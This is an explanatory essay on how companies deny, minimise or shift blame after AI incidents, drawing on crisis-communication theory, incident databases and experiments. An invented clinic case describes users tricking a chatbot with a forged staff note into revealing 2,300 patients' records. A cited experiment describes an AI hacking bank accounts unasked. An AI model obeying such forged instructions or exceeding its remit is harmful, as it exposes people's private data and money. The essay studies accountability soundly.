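# How blame-shifting after AI incidents distorts the safety lessons learned

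## What is blame-shifting after an AI incident?

Blame-shifting after an AI incident means attributing its cause to another party: a supplier, a user, a victim, or the AI model itself. Two related defensive responses are denial and minimisation. Denial is a public claim that no incident occurred, that it caused no harm, or that the speaker was not responsible. Minimisation means admitting the incident but presenting the harm, or the speaker's control over it, as small. Public relations researchers have studied such responses since the 1980s, mostly to learn how an organisation can protect its reputation. The responses also matter to safety investigators, because any explanation of a failure suggests what to repair. When several companies contributed to the failure, each can publish an explanation that leaves the repair to someone else.

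### Incidents and parties

An AI incident is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system caused harm or unauthorised access. Published definitions differ on whether near harm counts. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual of a public archive of AI harms, defines an incident as any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The system need not be the main cause, but editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, counts only actual harm as an incident and calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm an "AI hazard". If a bank clerk stops a voice-cloning fraud at the last minute, the event is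 an incident under the archive's definition and a hazard under the OECD's. The definition used here includes unauthorised access because a company can truthfully report that an intruder, human or AI, did no known damage.

In a multi-party incident, two or more organisations contributed to the event, and their contributions are what matter for questions of blame. Security researchers use a similar term more loosely, and their counts can include companies that were only harmed. The Cyentia Institute's *2021 Ripples Across the Risk Surface* (2021) covers breaches that involve three or more interrelated companies, and its *2025 Ripples Across the Risk Surface* (2025) covers more than 1,500 such breaches between 2008 and 2024, which affected over 12,000 companies. These are data breaches in general, and few of them involve AI.

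The parties to an AI incident usually include a developer, which builds the model, and a deployer, which puts it to use, such as a bank that offers its customers a chatbot. A vendor supplies a service or component to either of them. Infrastructure suppliers are vendors that provide computers, storage or networks. An outside evaluator tests the model or the finished product for one of the other parties. The victim is the person or organisation harmed. One company can hold several of these roles, and a victim can also contribute to the incident. For example, a firm whose server a model breaks into may have left the default password in place.

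Existing records don't separate some of these roles. Atherton and McGregor's "developer" includes whoever supplied the technology, so a vendor can be recorded only as a developer. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents in the same archive, sorts the actors into developers, deployers and harmed groups. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's model reporting form. The person reporting must state how the AI system relates to the incident, with "direct cause" and "contributing factor" among the choices. The form has a single optional field for the organisations that developed or deployed the system. A completed form can therefore record what the AI system contributed without showing what each company did.

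### Benoit's catalogue of excuses

The best-known catalogue of defensive statements comes from the communication scholar William Benoit (1997), in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*. He begins with what an accusation consists of. An audience must hold the company responsible for an act, and it must find the act offensive. Without both, the company's image is safe. He then sorts the possible replies into five families, given here with invented AI examples:

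- Denial: the company claims that the act never happened, that it harmed nobody, or that somebody else did it. ("No customer data left our systems.")
- Evading responsibility: the company pleads provocation, accident, good intentions, or a lack of information or control. ("We had no way to know that the model would obey instructions hidden in a web page.")
- Reducing offensiveness: the company plays down the harm, recalls its good record, compares the act with worse ones, sets it against some larger benefit, attacks the accuser or pays compensation. ("The agent deleted eleven files out of four million.")
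- Corrective action: the company promises to undo the damage or prevent a repeat. ("From Monday a person will approve every payment that the agent proposes.")
- Mortification: the company confesses and asks for forgiveness. ("We released this too early, and we are sorry.")

Real statements combine strategies from different families. In July 2016 a security robot made by the company Knightscope collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. Knightscope's statement included an apology, but it also cited the robots' record of 25,000 miles and 35,000 hours without a reported incident and described their nearly 30 sensors. Benoit's term for citing such strengths is bolstering, which is a way of reducing offensiveness. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, a short guide for companies replying to an entry in the database, uses the statement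 as an example and notes that it had few details on how Knightscope would prevent another collision.

Benoit classifies blame-shifting as a form of denial because the company still rejects responsibility. For safety purposes, distinguishing it from flat denial is useful. A company that flatly denies an incident proposes no repair, whereas one that shifts the blame admits that something went wrong and names a cause, which implies a repair for someone else to make. Silence is different from both. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of how organisations have responded to AI incidents, uses "avoidance" only for non-response, material delay and deliberate non-disclosure.

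### Coombs's rule for matching response to blame

Benoit lists the options but gives no rule for choosing among them. W. Timothy Coombs, another communication scholar, supplied one in his situational crisis communication theory. The theory rests on a finding from psychology that people look for the causes of bad events and place them either inside an organisation or outside it. The more responsibility people attribute to the organisation, the more its reputation suffers.

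Coombs, in *Crisis Communication as Course Correction*, groups crises by how much responsibility the public tends to attribute to the organisation. In the victim cluster, the organisation is harmed along with everyone else, for example by a natural disaster or by a stranger tampering with its product, and people attribute very little responsibility to it. The accidental cluster covers technical failures, for which attribution is low. The preventable cluster (called "intentional" in earlier versions of the theory) covers human error, management misconduct and data breaches, for which attribution is strong. A history of similar crises or a bad prior reputation raises attribution in any cluster.

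Coombs also groups the responses. A company that denies may claim no responsibility, scapegoat someone else or attack its accuser. A company that diminishes offers an excuse, which plays down its responsibility, or a justification, which plays down the damage. A company that rebuilds offers compensation or a full apology. Coombs's later chapter calls this last group "deal". He advises companies to be more accommodating to victims as attributed responsibility rises. Before any of these responses, he wants an "ethical base response", in which the company tells people how to protect themselves, expresses concern and explains what it is doing to prevent a repeat. That is enough when attributed responsibility is low or moderate. When it is high, the company should add an apology, compensation or both.

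Coombs's *State of Crisis Communication* reserves denial for rumours and misinformation. It advises against denial even when responsibility is unclear, because a company that denies responsibility and then turns out to bear a little of it suffers more than if it had never denied it. The bad response becomes a "double crisis". Coombs's example in the later chapter is Volkswagen, which tried to blame its diesel scandal on a few engineers. The public saw the problem as systemic, and the bad coverage continued.

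Under this rule, how a company should respond depends heavily on how the event is first described. Suppose a chatbot discloses private records. "Criminals manipulated our chatbot" puts the company in the victim cluster. "The model malfunctioned" classifies the event as an accident, and "we gave the chatbot access to every record" classifies it as preventable. All three descriptions can be true of the same leak, but only the last commits the company to an apology.

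### What neither theory measures

Both theories are about reputation, and neither includes a measure of whether the failure still exists. Benoit writes that in judging an accusation, "perceptions are more important than reality". By corrective action he means a promise, and his concern about an empty one is that it may backfire, as Exxon's boasts of a "swift" and "competent" clean-up did after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, when newspapers reported otherwise. For Coombs, a good response limits damage to the company's reputation, to people's intention to buy and to what they tell their friends. He says that for outsiders, the crisis ends when the media lose interest. A company could leave a fault in place and still do well on all these measures, provided nobody noticed. *Prescribing versus describing* reports an experiment that compared Benoit's five families within a single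 product-harm crisis. Reducing offensiveness did more for the company's reputation than corrective action did.

This is hardly a fault in the theories, which were meant as advice for communicators. Benoit tells companies that are to blame to admit it at once, partly because he thinks it is right, and Coombs puts victims ahead of reputation. But a reader who wants to know whether a system is now safer needs other information. The AI Incident Database's guide comes closer, since under it a company should explain what happened, why it happened, and what the company has done or will do to repair the harm and prevent a repeat. Even this guide only covers what a statement should contain, so a company can satisfy it with a promise before changing any code.

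### Four true statements about one leak

In an invented case, a chain of medical clinics with 400,000 patients puts a chatbot on its website to answer logged-in patients' questions about appointments and test results. An AI developer built the model and the connector software that lets it use outside tools. A vendor supplied the tool that looks up patient records. A security firm tested the chatbot in March, and the developer updated the model in May. In June, some users find that the chatbot will look up anyone they name if they paste in a note that seems to come from clinic staff. Over nine days, it shows them the records of 2,300 other patients. Each of the four organisations issues a statement.

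| Party | Statement | Repair it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | "Nobody breached our systems. A third-party tool returned records to people who had no right to see them." | The vendor adds an identity check to its tool. |
| Vendor | "Our tool worked as documented. It answered valid requests from the chatbot." | The developer trains the model to refuse such requests. |
| Clinics (deployer) | "A small number of users deliberately deceived the chatbot. The leak touched fewer than 1% of our patients." | The clinics ban the users and block the wording of the note. |
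| Security firm (evaluator) | "The chatbot passed every test in the agreed scope. The developer later updated the model." | Someone pays for a new test after every update. |

Every statement is true. The developer and the vendor blame each other's product. The clinics blame their users and also minimise the harm. The security firm says it did not know about the later version, which Benoit would classify as evading responsibility.

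None of them mentions that the chatbot used a single key that opened the records of all 400,000 patients. A key is a long code that works like a password, and software needs one to retrieve records. The vendor issued keys with this much access by default, the developer's connector could carry only one key per customer, and the clinics installed the connector. The security firm had tested with a key that opened a set of made-up records, and never asked which records the live key would open.

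None of the four repairs would have contained the leak. The vendor's identity check would have nothing to check, because a request for Mrs Okafor's file arrives under the clinics' key and doesn't show whether Mrs Okafor or a stranger is typing. The developer's retraining would make the trick work less often, until someone finds better wording. Banned users can register again. The new test, with the same made-up records, may well show that the chatbot follows a forged note, but it cannot show how much the live key opens. A separate key for each logged-in patient, opening only that patient's file, would have contained the leak, because a deceived chatbot could then fetch only what the user was entitled to see. No company can complete this repair alone, because the vendor has to issue the new keys, the developer has to rewrite the connector and the clinics have to switch over.

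Research on AI supply chains suggests that this pattern is common. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), drawing on earlier interviews with engineers, describes how people in a modular chain take responsibility only for the components they directly control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that some risks arise from how several suppliers' technologies interact, not from any single bad decision, and may stay hidden until the system is in use. When records are also poor, the result is what *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

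### When another party really was at fault

Sometimes the party being blamed did cause the harm, as in Benoit's example of Tylenol, the American painkiller. After somebody poisoned capsules and customers died, the maker denied responsibility and blamed an unknown, insane person. Benoit considers both moves successful. The maker hadn't poisoned anyone, but it did control how easily a stranger could open the product. It changed that by introducing tamper-resistant packaging after the first poisonings and giving up capsules after the second.

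Exxon blamed the captain of the *Exxon Valdez*. He may well have been at fault, but Exxon had hired him and given him command of the ship, so, as Benoit points out, the company would at best share the responsibility. The problem with Exxon's account is that it left out the company's own role.

Whether or not the accusation is correct, we can test an account by asking if it leaves out a contributing factor within the speaker's control. A contributing factor is a condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less harmful. It is within the speaker's control if the speaker could have changed it, by its own decision, before the incident. An account that leaves out such a factor is defensive framing, even if every sentence in it is accurate. Defensive framing means choosing facts, causes and comparisons that protect the speaker.

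In the clinic case, the developer, the vendor and the clinics all shift blame, because each had a decision to make about the key and none mentions it. The security firm is harder to judge. It could have asked about the live key, or at least reported that it had not tested one, but the clinics set the scope and might have ignored the warning. If the clinics said "our vendor failed to protect your records", that would be blame-shifting in this case. It would be a correct finding if thieves had broken into the vendor's own computers and copied the records there, and nothing the clinics did had made that easier or worse.

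Accounts that blame the model deserve particular suspicion. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, lists "the algorithm made a mistake" among the ways people reduce their own responsibility. A model's behaviour does contribute to most AI incidents, but a developer trained the model and decided when to release it, and a deployer decided what it could access. If either of them blames only the model, it has nearly always left out its own contribution.

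A court would settle more than this test, which does not establish that anyone lied or divide the blame into shares. Lawyers have proposed fuller rules that also rely on control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would hold whoever controls a layer of an AI system liable for a failure in that layer, and a document naming a downstream company as the system's owner would not be enough to shift that liability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* weighs control together with each party's contribution, knowledge and capacity to prevent the harm. Knowledge also affects when to apply the test. A company that speaks on the first day may not have found its own mistake yet, so it seems fairer to judge the account it gives after it has had time to look.

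Finding out the contributing factors is also difficult in practice. In the clinic case, the companies' own configuration files and contracts show that there was only one key, but patients and reporters cannot see them. Atherton and McGregor warn their editors that an institution's own documents can be authoritative about what it did while remaining "self-protective about responsibility".

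## How often do companies deny or minimise AI incidents?

Researchers have found denials in about 4% of the AI incidents for which a news report mentions any response, but nobody has counted how often companies minimise incidents. The 4% figure depends heavily on which articles the researchers used and what they counted as a denial. Other studies have counted how often companies publicly answer for an incident at all, and how often they report one to investors.

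### Denials in the news

The 4% comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, which examined 9,705 entries from three public databases: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database; 1,478 from the AIAAIC Repository, a similar archive of AI incidents and controversies; and 7,027 from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which groups news reports from around the world. For each entry, a language model, GPT-5-mini, read the first news article that the database linked and listed what anyone had done in response. It found no response in 2,803 articles, and a formatting fault removed nine more entries. The model then gave each of the remaining 6,893 up to five labels from a list of 32 types of response.

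Of the 23,994 labels, 288 (1.2%) fell under "Avoidance and Denial". An incident could get this label only once, so it applied to 288 incidents, or 4.2% of those classified. Other responses were far more common. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest figure across the three databases.

| Response in the article | Share of classified incidents |
|---|---|
| Courts, police, regulators or legislators act | 33.5–44.6% |
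| Someone investigates the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Someone restricts or withdraws the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Someone pays compensation, or the system loses market access | 12.6–15.8% |
| Staff, users or victims get training or support | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

These shares include responses from parties other than companies. For example, a New York judge's fine against two lawyers and their firm for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented counted as a response. A company that issues a denial may also take corrective action. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in 2023, OpenAI said it believed it complied with the law, but it also blocked ChatGPT in Italy and remedied several violations before resuming the service.

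"Avoidance and Denial" has a single subcategory, whose written definition covers avoidance, open denial of harm or responsibility, and refusal to act. The 288 incidents therefore can't be divided into denials and silences, or into flat denials and blame-shifting. Minimisation has no label. If a company said its chatbot had misled "only a handful of customers" and then corrected the chatbot, the incident would probably appear only under the correction.

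The definition also leaves out a company's defences in court. Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. This is a very clear case of blaming the model, but it would count as litigation under the written rules.

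The language model's instructions left out those rules and gave only the names of the 32 types. The two people who checked its work on 300 incidents were also given only the names. They disagreed about denial more than about most other labels. One found it in 32 incidents and the other in 30, but only 20 incidents were on both lists. The model applied the label to 25, so the figure of 288 may be a little low. Some of the 288 are also doubtful. In one incident counted as denial, an engineer interrupted a company event to protest, and the firm's AI executive replied, "I heard your protest, thank you."

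A bigger undercount could have happened earlier, when the model listed the responses. Its instructions covered steps to contain, investigate or repair the harm, acknowledgements of responsibility, and "public-response actions", but didn't mention rejecting responsibility. An article in which the company said only that it had done nothing wrong might therefore have ended up among the 2,803 with no response. A second language model checked 26 of those articles and agreed with the first every time, but finding no errors in such a small sample is still compatible with an error rate of about 10%. That would be about 280 incidents, nearly as many as the whole denial category.

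The count probably also misses some denials because it uses only the first article, which may appear before a company has decided what to say.

### Who answers for an incident

Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports that contain a response, by which they originally meant an official public statement from an organisation that allegedly developed or deployed the system. *From Incidents to Insights* examines the results. By March 2025 the editors had tagged 163 of the database's 4,743 reports. These belonged to 48 of its 962 incidents, so 5% of incidents had any tagged response. The researchers read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents and found that only five tagged reports met the editors' definition. (The paper gives the total once as 64 and once as 163, but only 163 fits its statement that 97% of the tagged reports fell short.)

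Many of the other tagged reports are about people who had no part in causing the harm, such as victims, parents and legislators. One incident, in which fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, has 21 tagged responses and no known developer or deployer. Responses were not more likely when a company could be identified. A single company had both built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the incidents with a response.

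The remaining reports quote companies' replies to journalists or regulators. In these, the researchers found that companies "often" blamed a third party or the user, though they give no number. For example, Epic Systems, which makes software for hospitals, sold an algorithm to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at a hospital found that the algorithm made far more errors than advertised. A spokesperson replied that customers "had the ability to tailor the sepsis model to their specific practice". The complaint, however, was that the product did not perform as advertised, and hospitals had no control over the advertising, though they may well have been able to tailor the model.

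*Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-generated articles under the names of invented authors. Its publisher said it had licensed the articles from another company, which had assured it that humans wrote and edited them. If the supplier lied, it deserves much of the blame, but the publisher still decided to publish the articles and could have asked who the authors were.

The five official statements came after incidents that the companies could hardly have denied, such as the collision between Knightscope's robot and a small child. In all five, the companies said they intended to learn, but none explained what it had learned or would do differently. A company can also admit an incident and still minimise it. When Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, Google admitted "inaccuracies" in some historical images but added that showing a wide range of people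 was generally a good thing.

### The AI as a mirror

Companies were blaming users for AI failures well before the current chatbots. Prahl and Goh (2021), in *“Rogue machines” and crisis communication*, reviewed 23 AI failures, what the companies said afterwards and how the media covered them. Some responses were familiar from older crises and appear in catalogues of crisis responses such as Benoit's. Prahl and Goh also identified a newer strategy of exploiting the uncertainty about who is accountable for what an AI system does.

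In the "mirror" argument, a company says that its AI only reflects what people did with it, so the fault lies with users or society. This is usually partly true, because a model learns from human material and reacts to what users type. But the argument leaves out that someone chose that material and decided who could use the model.

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within 24 hours it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, an article from the US think tank New America, describes how some people responded that technology is neutral and that Tay had only reflected society. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, in a statement reproduced by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site. The company then wrote, "We take full responsibility for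 not seeing this possibility ahead of time."

A researcher could reasonably classify that statement as blame-shifting, an apology or both. It is more useful to apply the test from the clinic example and check whether the account leaves out something the speaker controlled. Microsoft admitted that it had failed to foresee the attack. It also mentioned the decision that exposed Tay to the attack, which was to let a huge number of strangers talk to it on Twitter. But it called Twitter "the logical place" to do so and did not count the decision among its mistakes.

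Prahl and Goh's 23 cases show that companies exploit this uncertainty, but are too few to show how often. Prahl and Goh mainly wanted to know whether each strategy worked on the public and the press, rather than how often companies used it.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, must disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used these filings to check whether companies had disclosed the kinds of harm that their AI systems went on to cause. The study began with 9,001 incidents from the same three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a registered company, and 1,901 of those had usable filings from both before and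 after the incident.

A language model sorted the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. Its labels agreed closely with those of a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. In 950 cases, half of the total, the company did not disclose the incident's type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. It disclosed the risk both times in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99 and only beforehand in seven.

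According to the study's summary, companies themselves report fewer than 2% of incidents (33 of 1,901, or 1.7%). This figure counts only incidents that a company reported in its own SEC filings. Of these, 27 were in the current reports that companies file between their regular ones, and six were in annual or quarterly reports. The figure excludes press statements, blog posts, apologies to customers and notices to other regulators, so the other 98% could include incidents that companies admitted publicly.

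Leaving an incident out of a filing is not a denial. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that a misleading AI-generated image in Google Search may be too small, relative to Alphabet's revenue, for the company to have to mention it. An earlier study they cite, by Samir Chincholikar and Robin Chawla, similarly found that companies mentioned the specific incident in 1.3% of cases.

The wording of the filings provides a little more evidence about minimisation. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already become real. There were 845 cases where a company disclosed the risk both before and after the incident. Companies left the passage unchanged in 378 of these cases and added something about the product, technology or harm involved in only 23. Tesla was one of the exceptions, naming its Full Self-Driving feature in its July 2022 filing after a fatal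 crash.

The filings also differ in whom they describe as harmed. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose type of risk a company disclosed at some point, the passages mention only harm to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and lost revenue. The law requires these filings for the benefit of investors, who need to know about fines, so although the framing looks defensive, it doesn't show that a company was hiding the harm its system had done to people.

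The study also leaves out companies that were not registered with the SEC, so the filings provide no evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, which develop some of the most widely used chatbots. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### What the databases miss

All these counts draw on databases that rely mostly on news reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions that the databases use. AIAAIC's definition requires that an event "becomes public", so it excludes any incident that a company successfully conceals. Coverage also depends on who submits reports. A few prolific contributors supply many of the AI Incident Database's reports, almost all of them in English. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that one contributor said they stop searching for articles about an incident when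 new ones add nothing interesting, or when they run out of time.

Public records also leave out cases where a developer finds a fault, retrains the model and tells nobody, because the evidence stays in the company's internal records. These cases would be hard to classify even with full information, since the company has both fixed the problem and hidden it. Other companies may have reported an incident to the authorities without the public hearing of it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to regulators but not to the public, and California's law on advanced AI models requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office.

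Many incidents in the databases have no known company that could have denied them. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 3,828 involved malicious use, such as scams with faked voices. In 1,706 of the malicious cases, they could not identify an organisation that had provided or deployed the system. Including such cases makes denial look rarer than it is among incidents where a known organisation could have been asked to explain.

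Motive is even harder to establish. News articles seldom show what a company knew and when, or whether it kept quiet on purpose. Sometimes the company doesn't know about the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company that says "we have seen no sign of a problem" may be accurately describing what its monitoring detected.

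A company's comment may also be missing from an article because the reporter did not ask for one, or asked only an hour before publication. An article is evidence of avoidance only if it states that the company declined to comment or did not reply, and even then the company may have replied later.

### A range instead of a rate

The share of incidents that received a response can vary greatly with the definition of "response". *From Incidents to Insights* reports a response for 5% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, while *When AI Fails, What's Next?* reports one for 95% of the entries it took from the same database (1,136 out of 1,200). The first paper counts incidents that the database's editors tagged as having a response, and the second counts any action by anyone, from a lawsuit to an apology.

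In the larger study, the 288 incidents labelled as denial or avoidance make up 3% of all 9,705 entries. The share would rise to 32% if the 2,803 articles with no response were all cases of a company avoiding the question. Some certainly were not, because the model also put articles in this group that did not describe an actual incident. The true share for incidents in the news is probably well below 32%, but the data do not show how far below.

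Open denial therefore seems to be uncommon in the first news report of an AI incident, but this does not show that companies are usually candid. There is no published rate for blame-shifting, although it was frequent among the quotations that journalists and regulators obtained. To measure the rate, researchers would need incidents whose contributing factors an outside inquiry had established. They could then collect everything each company said over the following months and check which factors it left out.

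## Why do companies shift blame, and does it work?

Companies shift blame partly to protect their reputations and partly because an admission can cost them money in court, under a contract or with an insurer. In experiments, blaming a supplier sometimes protects a company's reputation better than apologising does. But it tends to backfire for large companies, and a flat denial works poorly once an inquiry contradicts it. Researchers know less about the legal and financial motives, which may matter more because they can affect what investigators write down as well as what the company says in public.

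### Denial, excuse and apology

In most of the experiments, participants read about an invented company and its crisis, see one of several replies chosen at random, and then rate the company. *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication* (Choi, 2024) used an AI incident. Its 532 US participants read about Hexxa, a company whose AI recruiting tool had favoured men. Hexxa either denied ever using the tool to evaluate candidates, made the excuse that it had not meant to discriminate, or apologised and promised to find a solution. Participants rated its reputation from 1 to 7 before they learned of the incident and again after reading the reply.

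| Hexxa's reply | Reputation before | Reputation after |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 4.18 | 3.83 |
| Excuse | 4.05 | 4.15 |
| Apology | 4.02 | 5.02 |

After the incident, the apology did better than the denial by about 0.8 standard deviations (d = 0.8), which psychologists usually call a large effect. The excuse did not do significantly better than the denial.

After the apology, Hexxa's rating was a full point higher than at the start. A real company is unlikely to improve its reputation by running a biased hiring tool and then apologising. Participants had known of Hexxa for only a few minutes, though, so the apology made up much of what they knew about it. The ranking of the three replies is therefore more believable than the size of the gain.

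Choi also varied how much concern the replies expressed. Hexxa's reputation averaged 4.71 after replies with the most caring language, which included plans to prevent a repeat, and 3.90 after replies with none. That difference is about two-thirds as large as the gap between apology and denial. Participants never learned whether Hexxa carried out its plans.

Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) found nearly the opposite in an earlier experiment, reported in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*. They tested replies from a company accused of corruption. When the evidence was weak, denial restored trust better than an apology. Even when the evidence was strong, denial did more to restore belief in the company's integrity and goodwill, and did as well as an apology in restoring belief in its ability and people's willingness to trust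 it.

The type of accusation may explain the difference. According to research that Fuoli and colleagues cite, people treat one dishonest act as good evidence of a dishonest character, but don't treat one poor performance as good evidence of incompetence. An apology for corruption therefore confirms people's suspicion that the company is dishonest, while an apology for a mistake does less damage to its reputation. Most of the earlier experiments in which apologizing worked best were about accidents, and Choi's participants may have seen the biased tool as a mistake too.

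If this explanation is right, an AI developer whose model malfunctioned unexpectedly loses fairly little by apologising, while one that knew about the fault and released the model anyway has more to gain from denying it, at least at first.

No single experiment can settle which reply works best. Ma and Zhan (2016) combined the research on Coombs's theory in a meta-analysis, *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*. Coombs accepted in his response, *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, that the theory has limits and that other guidance may serve communicators better outside those limits.

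### Blaming a supplier

*Who can afford to blame?* (Baghi and Antonetti, 2024) reports the experiments closest to a multi-party incident, which compared blaming another party with apologising. In the first, 422 people read that a chocolate maker's supplier had used child labour. If the chocolate maker was large, participants thought it less ethical when it blamed the supplier than when it apologised (d = 0.48), and they were less willing to buy from it. A small artisan company seemed to gain slightly from blaming the supplier, but that difference could easily have been chance.

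A second experiment, with 608 people, was about a sports retailer that blamed a corrupt senior buyer. Blaming him helped if the retailer was known for its charity work (d = 0.32) and made no difference if it was known for treating small shops and its own staff badly. The third experiment, with 503 people, used the chocolate maker again and varied both its size and its reputation for charity.

| Chocolate maker | Effect on perceived ethics of blaming the supplier instead of apologising |
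|---|---|
| Large, no known charity work | Worse (d = 0.59) |
| Large, known for charity work | Better (d = 0.35) |
| Small, no known charity work | Better (d = 0.32) |
| Small, known for charity work | Better (d = 0.45) |

Baghi and Antonetti argue that people penalise large companies out of suspicion and give friendly-seeming ones the benefit of the doubt. Another possible reason is that people expect large companies to control their suppliers, since a large chocolate maker can afford to inspect farms. But that wouldn't explain why charity work helps, because a donation doesn't show how well a company inspects its farms. If Baghi and Antonetti are right, people are judging the company's character, and their judgement is a poor guide to who could have prevented the harm.

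How much the audience cares about the incident also matters. In the fourth experiment, 203 people read about contaminated apple juice from a company known for its charity work. Those who were very concerned about the contamination rejected the company's attempt to blame the supplier. No participant in any of the experiments was a victim, and real victims might be even harder to persuade.

In all these stories, the accused party had done something wrong. The researchers chose such cases because they consider blaming the innocent unethical and expect it to backfire. But the chocolate maker had chosen its supplier, and participants who accepted its account had no particular reason to ask how it made that choice.

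*When Blame-Giving Crisis Communications are Persuasive* (Antonetti and Baghi, 2019) reports four earlier experiments, which found that blaming an employee or supplier could do better than an apology or silence. It worked only if a credible third party had identified the culprit and the company gave vivid details. It backfired when people doubted the company's honesty, a suspicion the researchers created by having some participants read about an unrelated electronics company that had faked its accounts. After an AI incident, a security firm could serve as the credible third party, even if the company that published its report had hired the firm and chosen the questions.

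There is little other research on how to communicate about failures that involve suppliers. *A Framework for Effective Corporate Communication after Cyber Security Incidents* (Knight and Nurse, 2020) reviewed 45 articles relevant to communication after data breaches. Fifteen dealt with share prices, and only one dealt with the complications of outsourcing.

### When an inquiry contradicts the denial

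Most of these experiments end soon after the company replies, before anyone has established the facts. In *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication*, Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016) had participants read about management misconduct and later learn whether the company had been responsible. Companies whose denials were contradicted suffered more damage to their reputations and made people angrier, which supported Coombs's warning about denial. The main study compared denial with silence and with positive action. When the company was found responsible, positive action left it with a significantly better reputation than either denial or silence.

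These results fit with those of Fuoli and colleagues, who deliberately measured only first reactions. A denial can work until it is contradicted. A company that falsely denies responsibility is betting that nobody with authority will contradict it, which is more likely where investigations are rare or their findings stay private. For most AI incidents in the public databases, no outside inquiry has published its findings, so a company might reasonably expect its denial to go unchallenged.

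The opposite approach is to disclose bad news before anyone else does, which crisis researchers call "stealing thunder". In an interview for Emerald Publishing's *Crisis communication*, Coombs says research consistently finds benefits from it, although companies with bad reputations benefit less. This is bad for safety, because a company with a record of failures has less reason to disclose the next one.

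Giving details helps a company when its denial is true. *The Effects of Corrective Communication and Employee Backup* reports an experiment with 817 US adults in which a company facing false information did better when it explained the facts than when it only rejected the claim. Support from its employees also helped. But the experiments on blaming suppliers show that detail makes a message more persuasive even when the message is incomplete.

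### Blaming users

In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) tested the "mirror" argument that users are to blame for an AI's bad behaviour. In their main experiment, 586 US participants read a news report about an airline's faulty chatbot. The report blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. The airline then blamed customers, with or without expressing empathy for them.

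When the airline expressed no empathy, its reputation averaged 3.96 out of 7 if the news report had also blamed customers and 3.46 if the report had blamed someone else. When the airline expressed empathy, the average was about 4.3 in both cases. So a few sympathetic words helped most when the airline's account contradicted the report.

The researchers conclude that an empathetic mirror reply can significantly reduce the damage to a company's reputation, but their experiment shows only that it works better than an unsympathetic one. Every participant saw the airline blame its customers, so the results can't show whether apologising or saying nothing would have worked better.

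In a smaller study for the same paper, 58 US consumers read a news report about a chatbot failure and said who they thought was responsible. They disagreed with each other, whichever party the report had blamed. Prahl and Goh thought companies were exploiting this kind of uncertainty.

### Blaming the AI

Whether a company can successfully blame its AI depends on which company it is. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In the first, a user asked the AI only to make money, and it hacked the accounts without being told to. The 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. When a user in the second experiment explicitly ordered the hacking, the user's rating was higher, at 82 compared with the AI's 62.

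The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer knew from its own tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer hadn't run the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally causal in both versions, which is a little surprising, since knowingly releasing a dangerous system seems worse. Adding the developer lowered the user's causal ratings compared with the earlier experiments but hardly changed the AI's. The user's ratings dropped most when the user had asked only for money, although in this story the user had also left the AI unsupervised.

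Blaming the AI therefore seems to help a developer only a little, at least when the audience knows what the developer failed to do. A user of the AI has more to gain from blaming the developer. A company that deploys an AI might benefit in the same way, but the experiments did not include such a company.

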